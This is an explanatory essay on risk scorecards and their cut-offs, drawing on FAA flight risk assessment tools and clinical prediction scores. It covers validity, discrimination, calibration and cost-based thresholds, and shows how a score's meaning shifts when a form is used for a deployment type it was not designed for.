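# Risk scorecards with cut-offs, applied to deployments they were not designed for

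## What a risk scorecard is and what it means for one to be valid

A risk scorecard is a list of questions about a planned operation, with points attached to the answers. Before the operation starts, somebody adds up the points and compares the total with a cut-off. The operation goes ahead if the total is below the cut-off, and stops or needs a more senior person's approval if the total is above it. Pilots fill in such forms before take-off, heart surgeons use them to estimate a patient's chance of dying in surgery, and lenders use them to accept or refuse a loan. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) applies the format to AI agents, which are systems that carry out steps through tools, such as running code or sending messages. It rates 40 of an agent's capabilities from 0 to 3, and fixed rules convert the ratings into a level.

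Designers build a scorecard for a particular kind of operation, or deployment type, such as charter flights or open-heart surgery, and each type has its own hazards. Problems arise when an organisation uses the scorecard for another deployment type without changing the points or the cut-off.

### One form, filled in

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) promotes scorecards to pilots under the name Flight Risk Assessment Tool, or FRAT. Its Safety Team offers private pilots a spreadsheet that adds up the score. The FAA's *Flight Risk Assessment Tools* groups the questions under four headings: the pilot, the aircraft, the environment and external pressures. The questions include how much rest the pilot has had, how many hours they have flown in this aircraft, and what the weather is at the destination.

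An older version is easier to follow by hand, because every item stands on the page with its points. The FAA's *Flight Risk Assessment Tool* (2007), which a group of turbine-aircraft specialists drew up after reviewing accident data, has 38 items. Eight concern the crew, 27 the operating environment and three the equipment. Each is worth between 2 and 5 points, and the crew counts every item that applies. The FAA works through a night flight from Dallas to an airport near Atlanta:

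| Item | Points | After changes |
|---|---|---|
| Captain has under 200 hours in this type of aircraft | 5 | 5 |
| First officer has flown under 100 hours in the last 90 days | 3 | 0 |
| Wet runway | 3 | 3 |
| Night operation | 5 | 5 |
| Crosswind above 15 knots | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 13 |

The imaginary company has two cut-offs. Nobody may fly if the score is above 25 points. If it is above a lower cut-off, the chief pilot must accept, reject or reduce the risk. In this example, the chief pilot keeps the captain but assigns a first officer who has flown more recently and picks another destination where no crosswind is expected. These changes bring the total down to 13.

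The FAA gives the lower figure as 20 in one paragraph and 15 in another. This is surely a slip, but it shows why the exact figure matters. If the chief pilot reviews only flights that score above 20, a flight that scores exactly 20 leaves without that review, despite the less current first officer and the crosswind.

The example contains all the parts of a scorecard. An item is one question or hazard. Its points are its weight, and the total is the sum of the points, sometimes with deductions. For instance, the FAA's *N 8900.442*, a notice to the agency's own inspectors, has them subtract points for precautions they have taken. The cut-off is the total at which the decision changes. Sign-off is the approval that a named person must give before the operation may proceed. No single item on the 2007 form can ground a flight. Severe turbulence adds 5 points, the same as flying at night or repositioning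 an empty aircraft, and that is far below either figure for the chief pilot's cut-off.

The Safety Team's spreadsheet sorts totals into coloured bands, and the FAA's *Flight Risk Assessment Tool (FRAT)* explains what the pilot should do in each. If the total is green, the pilot can go but should still look for ways to reduce the biggest risks. If it is yellow, the pilot should work on the high-scoring items, perhaps by waiting for better weather or taking a more familiar aircraft, and consult a designated contact such as a flight instructor if the total stays yellow. If it is red, the pilot should seriously consider cancelling unless the risks can be safely managed. Under an earlier, stricter edition of the FAA's *Flight Risk Assessment Tools*, the contact had to understand aviation safety, and a red flight was to be cancelled if nobody could make it safer.

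The private pilot's version has no sign-off in the full sense, because the contact offers an opinion and the pilot decides. The FAA tells pilots that the tool is not meant to make the go/no-go decision for them.

A total score has little meaning outside the form that produced it. A score of 22 is low risk on one pilot's form, described in Midwest Flyer's *Flight Risk Assessment Tools and You*, which treats anything under 25 that way. On the sample form in the FAA's *Risk Management Handbook* (2022), the same score falls in the "area of concern". *Factorial Validity of the Flight Risk Assessment Tool in General Aviation Operations* (Huang, Xie and Mendonca, 2020) studied the form used at Purdue University's flight school, where the cut-off is 16 and a pilot with 22 points would have to call off the flight. Forms also weight similar conditions differently. Purdue's adds 1 point for a night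 landing, while the 2007 form adds 5 for a night operation.

### Scorecards and checklists

A plain checklist confirms that someone has done certain steps or that certain conditions hold. The FAA's handbook prints one called IMSAFE, for illness, medication, stress, alcohol, fatigue and emotion. Under IMSAFE, a tired pilot has a problem to deal with, however good the other conditions are. The same handbook's scorecard also covers sleep, but there a bad night adds 2 points to a total that can still be low if the flight is easy. A scorecard therefore lets low risk on one item offset high risk on another, which a checklist does not allow.

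A form's name doesn't reliably show which kind it is. For example, NAAA (2025), the trade association of American crop-dusting pilots, uses the name FRAT for a list of yes/no questions, such as whether the pilot wears a helmet.

The FAA argues for adding up the scores because people consider hazards one at a time and underestimate their combined risk. That seems right. On the Dallas flight, five conditions that are unremarkable individually make the flight worth a second look. But a low total can hide one deadly item. Robert Wright, a former FAA executive, makes this objection in AVweb's *Risk Assessment Tools*. The FAA also lists it as a drawback in its own handbook, along with the concern that the score ranges may seem arbitrary to the pilot.

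### Valid for what?

Specialists in testing now ask whether a particular use of a score is justified, since a test can be valid for one purpose and not for another. *Assessing professional competence in optometry* recounts that they used to treat validity as a property of the test itself, as people still do when they call a form "validated". In *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup*, the evidence for a checklist on preparing a surgical robot is good enough to justify using it to give trainees feedback, but not yet to accredit anyone. *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions* makes the related point that evidence does not "travel" with a tool. Evidence that an exam shows medical students are ready to pass a paediatrics rotation does not justify using the exam to license paediatric residents to practise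 alone.

The measurement theorist Michael Kane turned this idea into a procedure in which you state what you are claiming when you act on a score, then test each claim. He identified four inferences, which *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* lists as scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications (the last is the decision). They form a chain, and *Validation of educational assessments* points out that any of them might be unjustified. Kane had exams in mind, but using a flight form involves much the same inferences.

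Scoring converts facts about the flight into points on the form. Hours in a logbook are hard to dispute, but "winter operation", worth 3 points, is vaguer, and the 2 points for a "stress factor" at Purdue depend on a student admitting to stress. Pilots also have a motive to cheat, and Wright notes that they can downgrade a risk until the total looks acceptable. This is harder at Purdue, where pilots fill in the form without knowing how many points each item is worth.

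Generalisation is the step from the items on the form to everything that could go wrong on this flight. It depends on whether the 38 items fairly sample the hazards and whether a second dispatcher would reach the same total. For an exam, we would ask whether thirty questions fairly sample the syllabus and whether a second examiner would give the same mark. Wright tried the Safety Team's spreadsheet on an imaginary flight across Washington State with a line of thunderstorms beyond the Cascade mountains. It flagged both airports for mountainous terrain but had no box for the storms. This was the 2018 version, but any finite list can have this kind of gap.

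Huang and colleagues tested something close to generalisation at Purdue. They applied factor analysis, a statistical method, to 1,832 completed forms to check whether items group together as the form's headings imply. One main measure of error was 0.13, above the 0.08 they would accept. Dropping 11 of the 33 items reduced the error to 0.07, and they call the result acceptable, although two other measures of fit fell to 0.69 and 0.76, well short of the 0.90 they had set as acceptable. The discarded items included forecast thunderstorms, which pilots had ticked once, and forecast turbulence, which they had ticked twice. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that cutting rarely ticked items might remove important hazards.

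Extrapolation is the inference from a flight's total score to its actual risk. For it to hold, flights that score 20 should have accidents or incidents more often than flights that score 13. The FAA's group identified its hazards partly from accident data, which is a reason to think the individual items matter, but much weaker support for the claim that their sum tracks risk. The Purdue study does not settle this either, because it did not compare scores with accidents or incidents.

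Even if a scorecard measures risk perfectly, its decision rule can be bad, because the cut-off may be in the wrong place or the person who signs off may be unable to do anything useful. The FAA's rule of thumb is that if every flight falls in the acceptable range under any conditions, the operator has probably set the cut-offs wrongly. At Purdue, the highest total among 1,832 flights in about three months of winter flying was 15 and the median was 3, so the form grounded nobody. All the flights may have been fine, instructors may have cancelled the bad ones before anyone filled in a form, or the cut-off of 16 may be too high to catch anything. The totals alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

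### Discrimination, calibration and external validation

Extrapolation takes only arithmetic once there are records of what happened after each score. Three terms recur, and the numbers used here to illustrate them are invented.

Discrimination is how well the scores rank riskier operations above safer ones. In a set of five flights, for example, the two that had an incident had scored 22 and 14, and the three uneventful ones had scored 18, 12 and 8. Pairing each incident flight with each uneventful one gives six pairs. The incident flight had the higher score in five of them, so discrimination is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would average 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

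Calibration is how closely the risk a score stands for matches the actual rate of harm. Suppose a company takes totals of 15 to 20 to mean one incident in 200 flights. Over 2,000 such flights, it should see about 10 incidents. If it sees 11, the score is well calibrated in that range, but if it sees 40, the score understates the risk fourfold. Poor calibration may not affect discrimination, because the ranking stays the same if every flight is four times as dangerous. It does matter for a cut-off, since whoever chose the cut-off presumably had some level of risk in mind. The FAA's 2007 form attaches no rate of harm to any total, so nobody can check its calibration without first deciding what rate a 13 or a 20 is supposed to mean.

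External validation means testing a score on cases other than those it was built from. A scorecard tends to look best on the data its designers used to set the points. Suppose a form built from 5,000 charter flights has a discrimination of 0.80 on those flights. Another company tries the form on 3,000 of its own flights, finds a discrimination of 0.65, and counts 30 incidents when the form's totals implied 10. The form has done badly on both discrimination and calibration, but how widely that result applies depends on what the second company flies. If it also flies charters, the test doesn't show how well the form works for air ambulances.

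### What can break when the operation changes

A form that has earned some trust in the work it was designed for can still fail when it is used unchanged on a different type of deployment. This can happen in at least five ways, one of which arises before the first inference in Kane's chain.

- A hazard is missing, so generalisation fails. APSU's *Flight Risk Assessment Tool (FRAT)*, a university's form for helicopter training, charges 3 points each for landing in a confined area, in dust or on a pinnacle. The FAA's 2007 form has no such items, and a helicopter crew using it would score nothing for them.
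- An item means something else, so scoring fails. Flying with a single pilot costs 5 points on the 2007 form, where it marks a departure from the usual two-person crew. In crop-dusting a lone pilot is normal. The item would add 5 to nearly every total and tell the operator almost nothing.
- The underlying risk differs, so extrapolation fails. Thirteen points might stand for one rate of accidents on charter flights between airports and a much higher one on night rescues.
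- Nobody fills in the form. If a company requires it only for flights with passengers, an empty ferry flight gets no score at all, and no cut-off can catch it.
- The wrong person approves, so the decision fails. A chief pilot who has only ever flown jets may be asked to sign off a helicopter landing on a ridge.

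## How the items, points and cut-offs are chosen

Scorecard designers can set the points by asking experts how much each hazard matters, which requires no data, or by fitting a statistical model to records of past cases and rounding the results. Most preflight forms rely on expert judgment, while most medical scores are based on records. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) traces scoring systems back to criminal justice work in the 1920s and notes that designers built some of the later ones from expertise alone.

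### Points from experts

The FAA told operators that the points on its 2007 form reflect each hazard's probability, its severity and its weight compared with the rest of the operation. The form doesn't show how the points were calculated, so a chief pilot cannot see why a wet runway is worth 3 points and twilight is worth 2. Operators may change any item if they first make a realistic assessment of the hazard.

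Chamberlain's *Building a Viable Flight Risk Assessment Process in Business Jet Operations* describes how one company used that freedom. The company, a charter operator in the American mountain west with a dozen aircraft, adopted the FAA form in 2008. The form adds 5 points for mountains, which almost every other flight involved, so the company's safety officer called one of the form's developers to ask whether they had to use that value. The developer explained how to tailor the form, but the managers kept the points and accepted higher totals.

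The managers rewrote two items that pilots never ticked, short rest before duty and a stopping distance above 80% of the runway. Either could mean that a charter crew had broken the rules, and pilots would not admit that on paper. The managers replaced the rest item with flying during the night-time low in alertness, and lowered the stopping-distance figure to 60%.

Points set by experts vary from company to company. AIN's *FRAT undermining your safety efforts* (2014) quotes a consultant's warning about this and gives an example in which a short runway scores 3.5, inexperienced pilots 4, and poor weather and an unfamiliar airport 4.5 each. The half-points suggest more precision than anyone is likely to have. JustHelicopters' *Risk Assessments* (2014) asks who sets these numbers and what they know about the reader's own flying. The experts may well be right, but without records of what happened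 after the scoring, nobody can show that a hazard should score 4 rather than 5.

### Points from a regression

Logistic regression, the usual method in medicine, estimates how much each fact about a patient multiplies the odds of a bad outcome. The odds are the chance that the outcome happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The coefficient for each fact is the logarithm of its multiplier. Adding the coefficients is the same as multiplying the odds by each multiplier in turn, which is why a sum of points can represent a risk.

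Yamauchi, Fornadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development of BK polyomavirus-associated nephropathy risk prediction in kidney transplant recipients*, give all the numbers needed to follow the process. They studied 560 transplant patients at a hospital in Utah, 75 of whom developed a viral kidney disease within a year. Three facts remained in the final model. Being over 50 multiplied the odds by 1.89, being male by 2.13 and having had an earlier kidney transplant by 2.94. The logarithms are 0.635, 0.754 and 1.080, and the patient's risk is:

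risk = 1 / (1 + e^(2.832 − 0.635A − 0.754M − 1.080T))

A, M and T stand for age, male sex and earlier transplant, and each is 1 for yes and 0 for no. (The published formula has a minus sign in place of the first plus, which would make the risks negative.)

To turn the coefficients into points, Yamauchi and colleagues divided each by the smallest and rounded, so that 1, 1.19 and 1.70 became 1, 1 and 2. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) describes two other common rules, which give different points for the same patients:

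| Item | Coefficient | Divide by the smallest | Round directly | Scale the largest to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 | 0.635 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Male | 0.754 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Earlier transplant | 1.080 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Rounding loses information. Under the published rule, a man over 50 with his first transplant and a younger woman with her second both score 2, but the formula puts their risks at 19% and 15%. If the largest coefficient were scaled to 5, they would score 6 and 5. Direct rounding also removes any item with a coefficient below 0.5, because the coefficient becomes zero. But rounding often does little damage to the ranking. Discrimination was 0.66 for the full formula and 0.65 for the points, both of which are weak.

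This method also involves judgement. Nikolić, Ninković and colleagues (*Development and temporal validation of a clinical prediction score*, 2026) gave 1 or 2 points to each of 12 predictors of blood clots after hip surgery, and used clinical judgement when a coefficient fell near the boundary. On later patients, their full model had a discrimination of 0.82 and the simple score had 0.81. Lee, Koshiaris and colleagues (*Development and external validation of a risk prediction score (DASHI)*, 2025) had four family doctors rank 54 possible predictors of heart attack and stroke after a chest infection or cold. They then used a regression on 3.8 million patients to set the weights for a five-item score. *FasterRisk* (2022) describes an algorithm, RiskSLIM, that fits whole-number points directly to the data, so it needs no separate rounding step.

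Regression needs many bad outcomes. Nikolić and colleagues had 221 clots for their 12 items when they built the score, or about 18 per item. At the same ratio, the FAA's 38 items would require about 700 accidents. No charter company will ever have that many, so an operator probably could not replace expert points with a regression on its own accidents.

### What completed forms can and cannot test

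Operators do have plenty of completed forms, and Huang and colleagues used Purdue's for the factor analysis described earlier. The forms came from flights in one aircraft type, the Cirrus SR20, mostly training flights. The researchers recorded each item as 1 if the pilot had ticked it and 0 if not.

This step removed the points from the data, so the results would have been identical if Purdue had given forecast thunderstorms 20 points instead of 2. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the weights. They could not have done so because they had no accident outcomes.

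Their shortened form also shows that a better statistical fit can make a worse safety tool. They dropped the items for under four hours of sleep (3 points) and four to six hours (2 points), but kept the one for six to eight hours (1 point). A pilot who had slept for three hours would therefore get no points for sleep, one fewer than a pilot who had slept for seven.

I think the trouble lies in the method.

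Factor analysis favours items that occur together, as correct answers do in an intelligence test, but hazards need not occur together. A thunderstorm and a sleepless night are both dangerous, even if one doesn't predict the other. Items that always occur together may count one hazard twice. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between the flight-operations and training headings, and suggest that some items overlap.

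### Deriving a cut-off from costs

A cut-off should depend on the benefit of going ahead and the loss if something goes wrong. Suppose a flight brings a benefit B, a mishap causes a loss L, and the probability of a mishap is p. Flying is then worth B − pL on average, and cancelling is worth zero, so the flight is worth making only if p is below B/L.

If a charter flight earns $5,000 and a crash costs $50 million (both figures are invented), the cut-off is a crash risk of 1 in 10,000. A medical evacuation has a larger benefit and could justify more risk. To find which total on its form corresponds to 1 in 10,000, the company needs a calibrated score. It also has to put a price on lives, which may be one reason companies don't write this calculation down.

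Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, give a more general formula for medicine. It weighs the costs of four outcomes: acting when there was a need (TP), acting when there was none (FP), failing to act when there was a need (FN), and rightly leaving things alone (TN). The cut-off is:

t = (FP − TN) / (FP + FN − TP − TN)

For a flight, acting means cancelling, which loses B whether or not the flight would have crashed, so TP and FP are both B. FN is L and TN is zero, so the formula reduces to B/L.

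Their example is surgery for suspected ovarian cancer. They score the harm of a missed cancer at 95, a detected one at 15 and a needless operation at 5, so the cut-off is 5/(5 + 95 − 15), or about 6%. At that level the model catches 98% of cancers and correctly clears 61% of harmless tumours. Counting a missed cancer as no worse than a needless operation would give a cut-off of 31%, which minimises the total number of errors but catches only 88% of cancers.

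The calculation can also start from a threshold and work back to the relative harm of the two errors. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* shows that a suggested threshold of 7.5% for starting statins implies that missing a case is about 12 times as bad as treating someone who didn't need it. This can't be done for Purdue's cut-off of 16, because no probability is attached to that total.

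### How designers choose cut-offs in practice

Few published scorecards seem to justify their cut-offs by the consequences of wrong classifications. Wynants and colleagues say that medical researchers often choose cut-offs ad hoc. *Risk prediction models for head and neck cancer* covers 14 models, only five of which had a reported cut-off. Two of those cut-offs were based on a level of predicted risk and three on measures of statistical performance.

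Cut-offs are chosen in different ways. *Maternal near-miss prediction model development in Bahir Dar city administration, Northwest Ethiopia* chose its cut-off with the Youden index, which adds the share of cases caught to the share of non-cases cleared and ignores the consequences of each kind of error. For *Update of a prediction model for postoperative shoulder stiffness*, four surgeons who knew that the average risk was about 10% picked cut-offs of 25%, 15% and 10%. The hospital programme in *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* comes closer to weighing consequences, since it shows clinicians how many alerts each threshold would produce before they choose one. *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?* criticises an official threshold, fixed at 3%, because costs and benefits differ between cancers.

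The cut-offs on flight forms are chosen no better. The FAA leaves them to operators, and Chamberlain's company took more trouble than most. It collected 734 forms over a summer and a winter, and found an average total of 13 with a standard deviation of 7.5. One manager proposed a cut-off 5 points above the average, equal to the score for one serious hazard, because accident reports so often seemed to involve "one more thing". The team instead decided to add a rounded standard deviation to the average, and required managers to be involved when a total was above 22, although the sum is closer to 20 or 21.

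The crew had to change something about the flight if it scored above a second cut-off of 36. The managers set this cut-off high enough to accommodate international flights, because a lower one might have lost business or encouraged pilots to ignore the procedure. They clearly took the benefit of flying into account, but they had no estimate of how likely a crash was at 36 points.

Chamberlain defends the method as much better than a guess. It picks out flights that are unusual for the company, but it measures only how unusual they are. If every flight had an additional 5-point hazard, the average and the cut-off would both rise by 5, and managers would review the same flights as before.

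### Why crude weights often work

There is a good case for scorecards even when nobody can justify the exact points. The psychologist Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), compared experts' predictions with simple weighted sums of the same information. Some of the sums used equal weights. Others used random weights, with only the direction of each variable fixed in advance. The figures are correlations with what actually happened, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless:

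| Prediction | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Oregon students' later ratings by staff | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the average judge every time and the regression in three rows out of four. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) describes one of Dawes's models, which predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex. Of 30 happy couples, 28 had sex more often than they argued, and all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex.

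Dawes explains this by saying that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the doctors had recorded did. The exact weights matter little because changing them barely alters the ranking. If X and Y are unrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80. Regression weights are unstable in small samples and need perhaps 15 or 20 observations per variable to outperform equal weights.

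So it may hardly matter whether night flying is worth 4 points or 5. But this assumes that the experts have chosen the right items and know whether each one raises or lowers the risk. A hazard missing from the form has a weight of zero, and changing the other weights won't add it to the score.

Two further conditions matter for flight forms. Dawes rescaled the variables to vary by the same amount before adding them, which gives rare items far more weight than equal points would. With this rescaling, forecast thunderstorms, ticked once on Purdue's form, would be worth about 21 times as much as six to eight hours of sleep, ticked on 54% of flights. Purdue gives thunderstorms 2 points and that amount of sleep 1. Dawes was also defending a way of ranking candidates. When critics objected that he had ignored the consequences of errors, he replied that most social choices involve picking the best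 from a set. A pilot deciding whether to accept a single flight also needs a cut-off, which correlations do not provide.

### Offsetting and hard stops

Adding points lets good answers make up for bad ones. Some forms subtract points for good answers. Purdue's takes off 1 if the instructor has an advanced teaching certificate, and JustHelicopters describes a form that takes off 2 for an instrument qualification. More often, a good answer adds nothing, which leaves more room below the cut-off. On Purdue's form, a flight with thunderstorms forecast en route and a pilot who had slept for three hours would score 5 if nothing else applied, and the cut-off is 16.

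A low maximum per item makes this worse. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a flight with no points has a one-in-a-million chance of crashing and that each point doubles it. A hazard that raises the chance to 1 in 10 would need about 17 points, but no item on the FAA's 2007 form is worth more than 5, which corresponds to a chance of 32 in a million. If the company's limit is 1 in 10,000, the cut-off lies between 6 and 7 points, so a flight with only this hazard passes, although its real risk is a thousand times the limit.

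A hard stop solves this by blocking the flight whenever a particular item is present, whatever the total. An item should be a hard stop if it raises the risk above B/L even when every other answer is good. Each hard stop will cancel some flights that would have been fine. It also gives pilots a stronger reason to leave the box blank, which pilots at Chamberlain's company were already doing when a tick might reveal a broken rule.

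Robert Wright, the former FAA executive, would drop the total. In AVweb, he recommends a National Business Aviation Association form that he helped to produce. The pilot looks for hazards under ten headings, rates the likelihood and severity of each hazard, and writes down what to do about it. A serious hazard keeps its own rating, however easy the rest of the flight is. But that rating comes from a risk matrix, which can put risks in the wrong order.

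### Where risk matrices go wrong

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other, and a colour or priority in each cell. Cox (2008) notes in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that national and international standards have encouraged their use, although little research has tested whether they improve decisions. He shows that a matrix can rate the smaller of two risks higher. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of his cases, about fuel leaks assessed under an American military standard.

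In an invented example, a company calls a yearly probability low if it is under 1% and high if it is over 10%. It calls a loss moderate if it is between $100,000 and $1 million, and major if it is larger. Its matrix colours a high probability of a moderate loss red and a low probability of a major loss yellow.

| Risk | Yearly probability | Loss | Colour | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
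| Damage while towing aircraft | 12% (high) | $120,000 (moderate) | Red | $14,400 |
| Hangar fire | 0.9% (low) | $9 million (major) | Yellow | $81,000 |

The company would deal with the towing damage first, although the fire costs it more than five times as much on average. The difference is lost because a $9 million loss falls in the same band as a $1.1 million loss. Moving the boundaries would rank this pair correctly but could misrank another, because risks with equal average losses lie along a curve and the cells are rectangles. The danger of misranking is greatest when the rarer events are more severe, as they often are in safety work. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains to project managers what a matrix needs for its colours to agree with the underlying numbers.

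Talbot (2018), a practitioner, accepts that risk matrices can mislead but thinks the discussion they prompt is sometimes more useful than the rating. The evidence on how well people read them is mixed. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* reports two online experiments with 2,699 participants. Matrices were not always better than plain text, but labels showing the uneven steps between bands helped people understand them.

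Preflight forms partly avoid the problem. Chamberlain points out that even a simple incident in a jet is expensive, so most forms treat severity as given and score only probability. Ranking hazards by probability would be correct if all mishaps were about equally severe, but not when one form covers both a scraped wingtip and a crash into a mountain.

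## Why the same score can mean a different risk in a new operation

Because the FAA's 2007 form attaches no risk to its totals, it takes an invented form to show how the meaning of a score changes from one kind of flying to another. Suppose a helicopter company carries passengers between airports and has enough records to know the log-odds of a mishap (the natural logarithm of the odds):

log-odds = −10 + 0.3 × points

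Each extra point raises the odds of a mishap by 35%. A mishap here can be as minor as a bent skid. A flight with 15 points has log-odds of −5.5, which is a risk of about 0.41%, or 1 in 246. The company allows a flight if it scores 15 or less. Under the B/L rule, this is the right cut-off if a mishap costs 246 times as much as a flight earns.

### A hazard that the form leaves out

The company now also lands surveyors on mountain ridges, and it uses the same form for this work. A ridge landing adds 1.5 to the log-odds of a mishap, which multiplies the odds by about 4.5, but the form has no item for ridge landings.

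| Points | Risk between airports | Risk with a ridge landing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02% | 0.09% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.41% |
| 15 | 0.41% | 1.8% |
| 20 | 1.8% | 7.6% |

A flight with 15 points now has a 1.8% chance of a mishap, which used to be the chance at 20 points. The missing item would have been worth 5 points, because 1.5 ÷ 0.3 = 5. To run no more risk than before, the company has to lower the cut-off for ridge flights to 10.

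Testing the form's discrimination may not reveal the problem. Suppose the company makes 30,000 flights, a third of them at each of 5, 10 and 15 points. The number of mishaps it should expect depends on which flights include a ridge landing:

| Flights with a ridge landing | Mishaps at 5 points | At 10 | At 15 | Total | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 9 | 41 | 52 | 0.75 |
| All | 9 | 41 | 180 | 230 | 0.75 |
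| Half, at every score | 6 | 25 | 110 | 141 | 0.75 |
| All at 5 and 10 points, none at 15 | 9 | 41 | 41 | 91 | 0.62 |

If every flight lands on a ridge, the company has 230 mishaps instead of the 52 the form implied. Discrimination is still 0.75, because the flights' order of risk hasn't changed. A safety manager who checked only the ranking would wrongly conclude that the form works on ridges.

When only some flights land on ridges, the form also ranks some flights in the wrong order. A ridge flight with 12 points has a risk of 0.74%, compared with 0.41% for an airport flight with 15. Whether a test of discrimination detects this depends on which flights have the hazard. If half the flights at every score land on a ridge, discrimination stays at 0.75, because a higher score still means more risk on average. The manager would find the fault only by adding the missing 5-point item and seeing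 discrimination rise to 0.80. If the ridge flights are the ones with low scores, discrimination drops to 0.62. This could easily happen, because a sensible company would attempt ridge landings only in daylight and good weather, which both lower the score.

A new cut-off can't fix the mixed case. Suppose half the flights at 15 points land at an airport, with a risk of 0.41%, and half land on a ridge, with a risk of 1.8%. Their average risk is 1.1%. The company could treat 15 points as a 1.1% risk, and its records would match, but no flight has that risk.

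Discrimination can also fall when nothing is wrong with the form. If every airport flight from a new base scored 10, the form could not rank them, but 0.09% would still be the right risk. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) explains when to expect this. A flight form predicts an outcome from its causes. If only the frequency of those causes changes, a well-calibrated score stays calibrated but its discrimination changes. A score that diagnoses a disease from its symptoms instead predicts a cause from its effects. If the disease becomes more common, that score keeps its discrimination but loses its calibration. Neither result holds when the new setting affects the outcome directly, as the ridge does. For a flight form, worse discrimination may only mean that the flights have become more alike, while worse calibration suggests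 that the form is missing something.

Medicine has real cases that resemble the company whose every flight lands on a ridge. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay*, built a model at one Chinese hospital to predict which patients would stay more than 12 days after an aortic repair. At a second hospital, 35% of patients stayed that long, compared with 21% at the first. The second group was slightly younger, which lowers the predicted risk, and their recorded health was otherwise similar, so something about the hospital probably lengthened the stays. Yet the model's discrimination was almost the same at both hospitals, 0.97 at the first and 0.96 at the second.

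The real risk in a new setting can also be lower than the score suggests. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* tests a model that predicts lung inflammation after radiotherapy. In 100 new patients, its discrimination was 0.72, compared with 0.71 originally, but the actual odds of inflammation were about a third of those it predicted.

Errors like these matter as soon as somebody applies a cut-off. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two scores for the ten-year risk of heart disease, which other researchers had tested on 2 million people in the UK. The scores had almost identical discrimination (0.771 and 0.776). With a cut-off of 20%, one would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the other would select 206 because it overestimated the risk.

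### An item whose effect changes

New work can also change how much an existing item matters. Suppose the helicopter company's form, like the FAA's, adds 5 points for repositioning an empty aircraft. Between airports this is correct, because flying empty adds 1.5 to the log-odds. On a ridge, an empty helicopter is lighter and has power to spare, so flying empty might matter less or even help. Leaving the ridge's own hazard aside, this is the risk of a flight that scores 15, including 5 points for being empty:

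| Effect of flying empty on the log-odds | Risk at 15 points |
|---|---|
| Grows to +3.0 | 1.8% |
| Stays at +1.5 | 0.41% |
| Disappears | 0.09% |
| Reverses to −1.5 | 0.02% |

A flight with passengers and 15 points still has a 0.41% risk in every row, so moving the cut-off to suit empty flights would make it wrong for flights with passengers. The company has to change the points instead. In the last row, an empty flight with 15 points is as safe as a full one with 5, and the form gives crews extra points for something that protects them.

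Unchanged discrimination can also hide this fault. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, simulated a model with one predictor. In the new population, they cut the predictor's effect from 3 to 2 but made patients differ 1.5 times as much on that predictor. Discrimination was 0.92 in both populations, because a weaker effect over a wider range separates patients just as well. If the effect had stayed at 3, discrimination would have been 0.96. They also tried a discrimination-based statistical test that other researchers had proposed for detecting differences between populations, and it detected a difference in no more than 3% of samples.

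Smart Triage, a model that sorts sick children on arrival at hospital, seems to be a real example of changed effects. It uses nine facts, including age, temperature and whether the parent is worried, to predict admission, readmission or death. Zhang, Wiens and colleagues (2024), in *Geographical validation of the Smart Triage Model by age group*, tested it at five hospitals in Uganda and Kenya. Discrimination was 0.81 for all children under five but only 0.62 for babies under a month old. When they re-estimated the weights for these newborns using the same nine facts, it rose to 0.83. The facts evidently contained the necessary information, but the old weights did not suit newborns. This result is tentative because the study included only 404 newborns and the new weights still need testing elsewhere.

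An item's apparent effect can change when people record the item differently, even if the hazard stays the same. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) describe clinicians who noted whether women with ovarian tumours were taking hormones. Depending on the clinician, between zero and about 20% of patients were recorded as taking them. Some clinicians had asked more thoroughly than others, and they disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. Better measurement won't reliably fix this, because a model can perform worse on data collected more strictly than the data its designers used.

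### A cut-off that no longer fits the costs

The cut-off can be wrong even if every probability is right. Suppose ridge flights were no more dangerous than airport flights with the same score, but a mishap cost twice as much because recovering a helicopter from a mountain is expensive. B/L would halve to 0.20%, and the cut-off would have to fall from 15 to 12. Suppose instead that a mishap cost the same as at the airport, but the flight was picking up an injured climber and was worth ten times as much as a charter. B/L would rise to 4.1%, and the cut-off should rise to 22.

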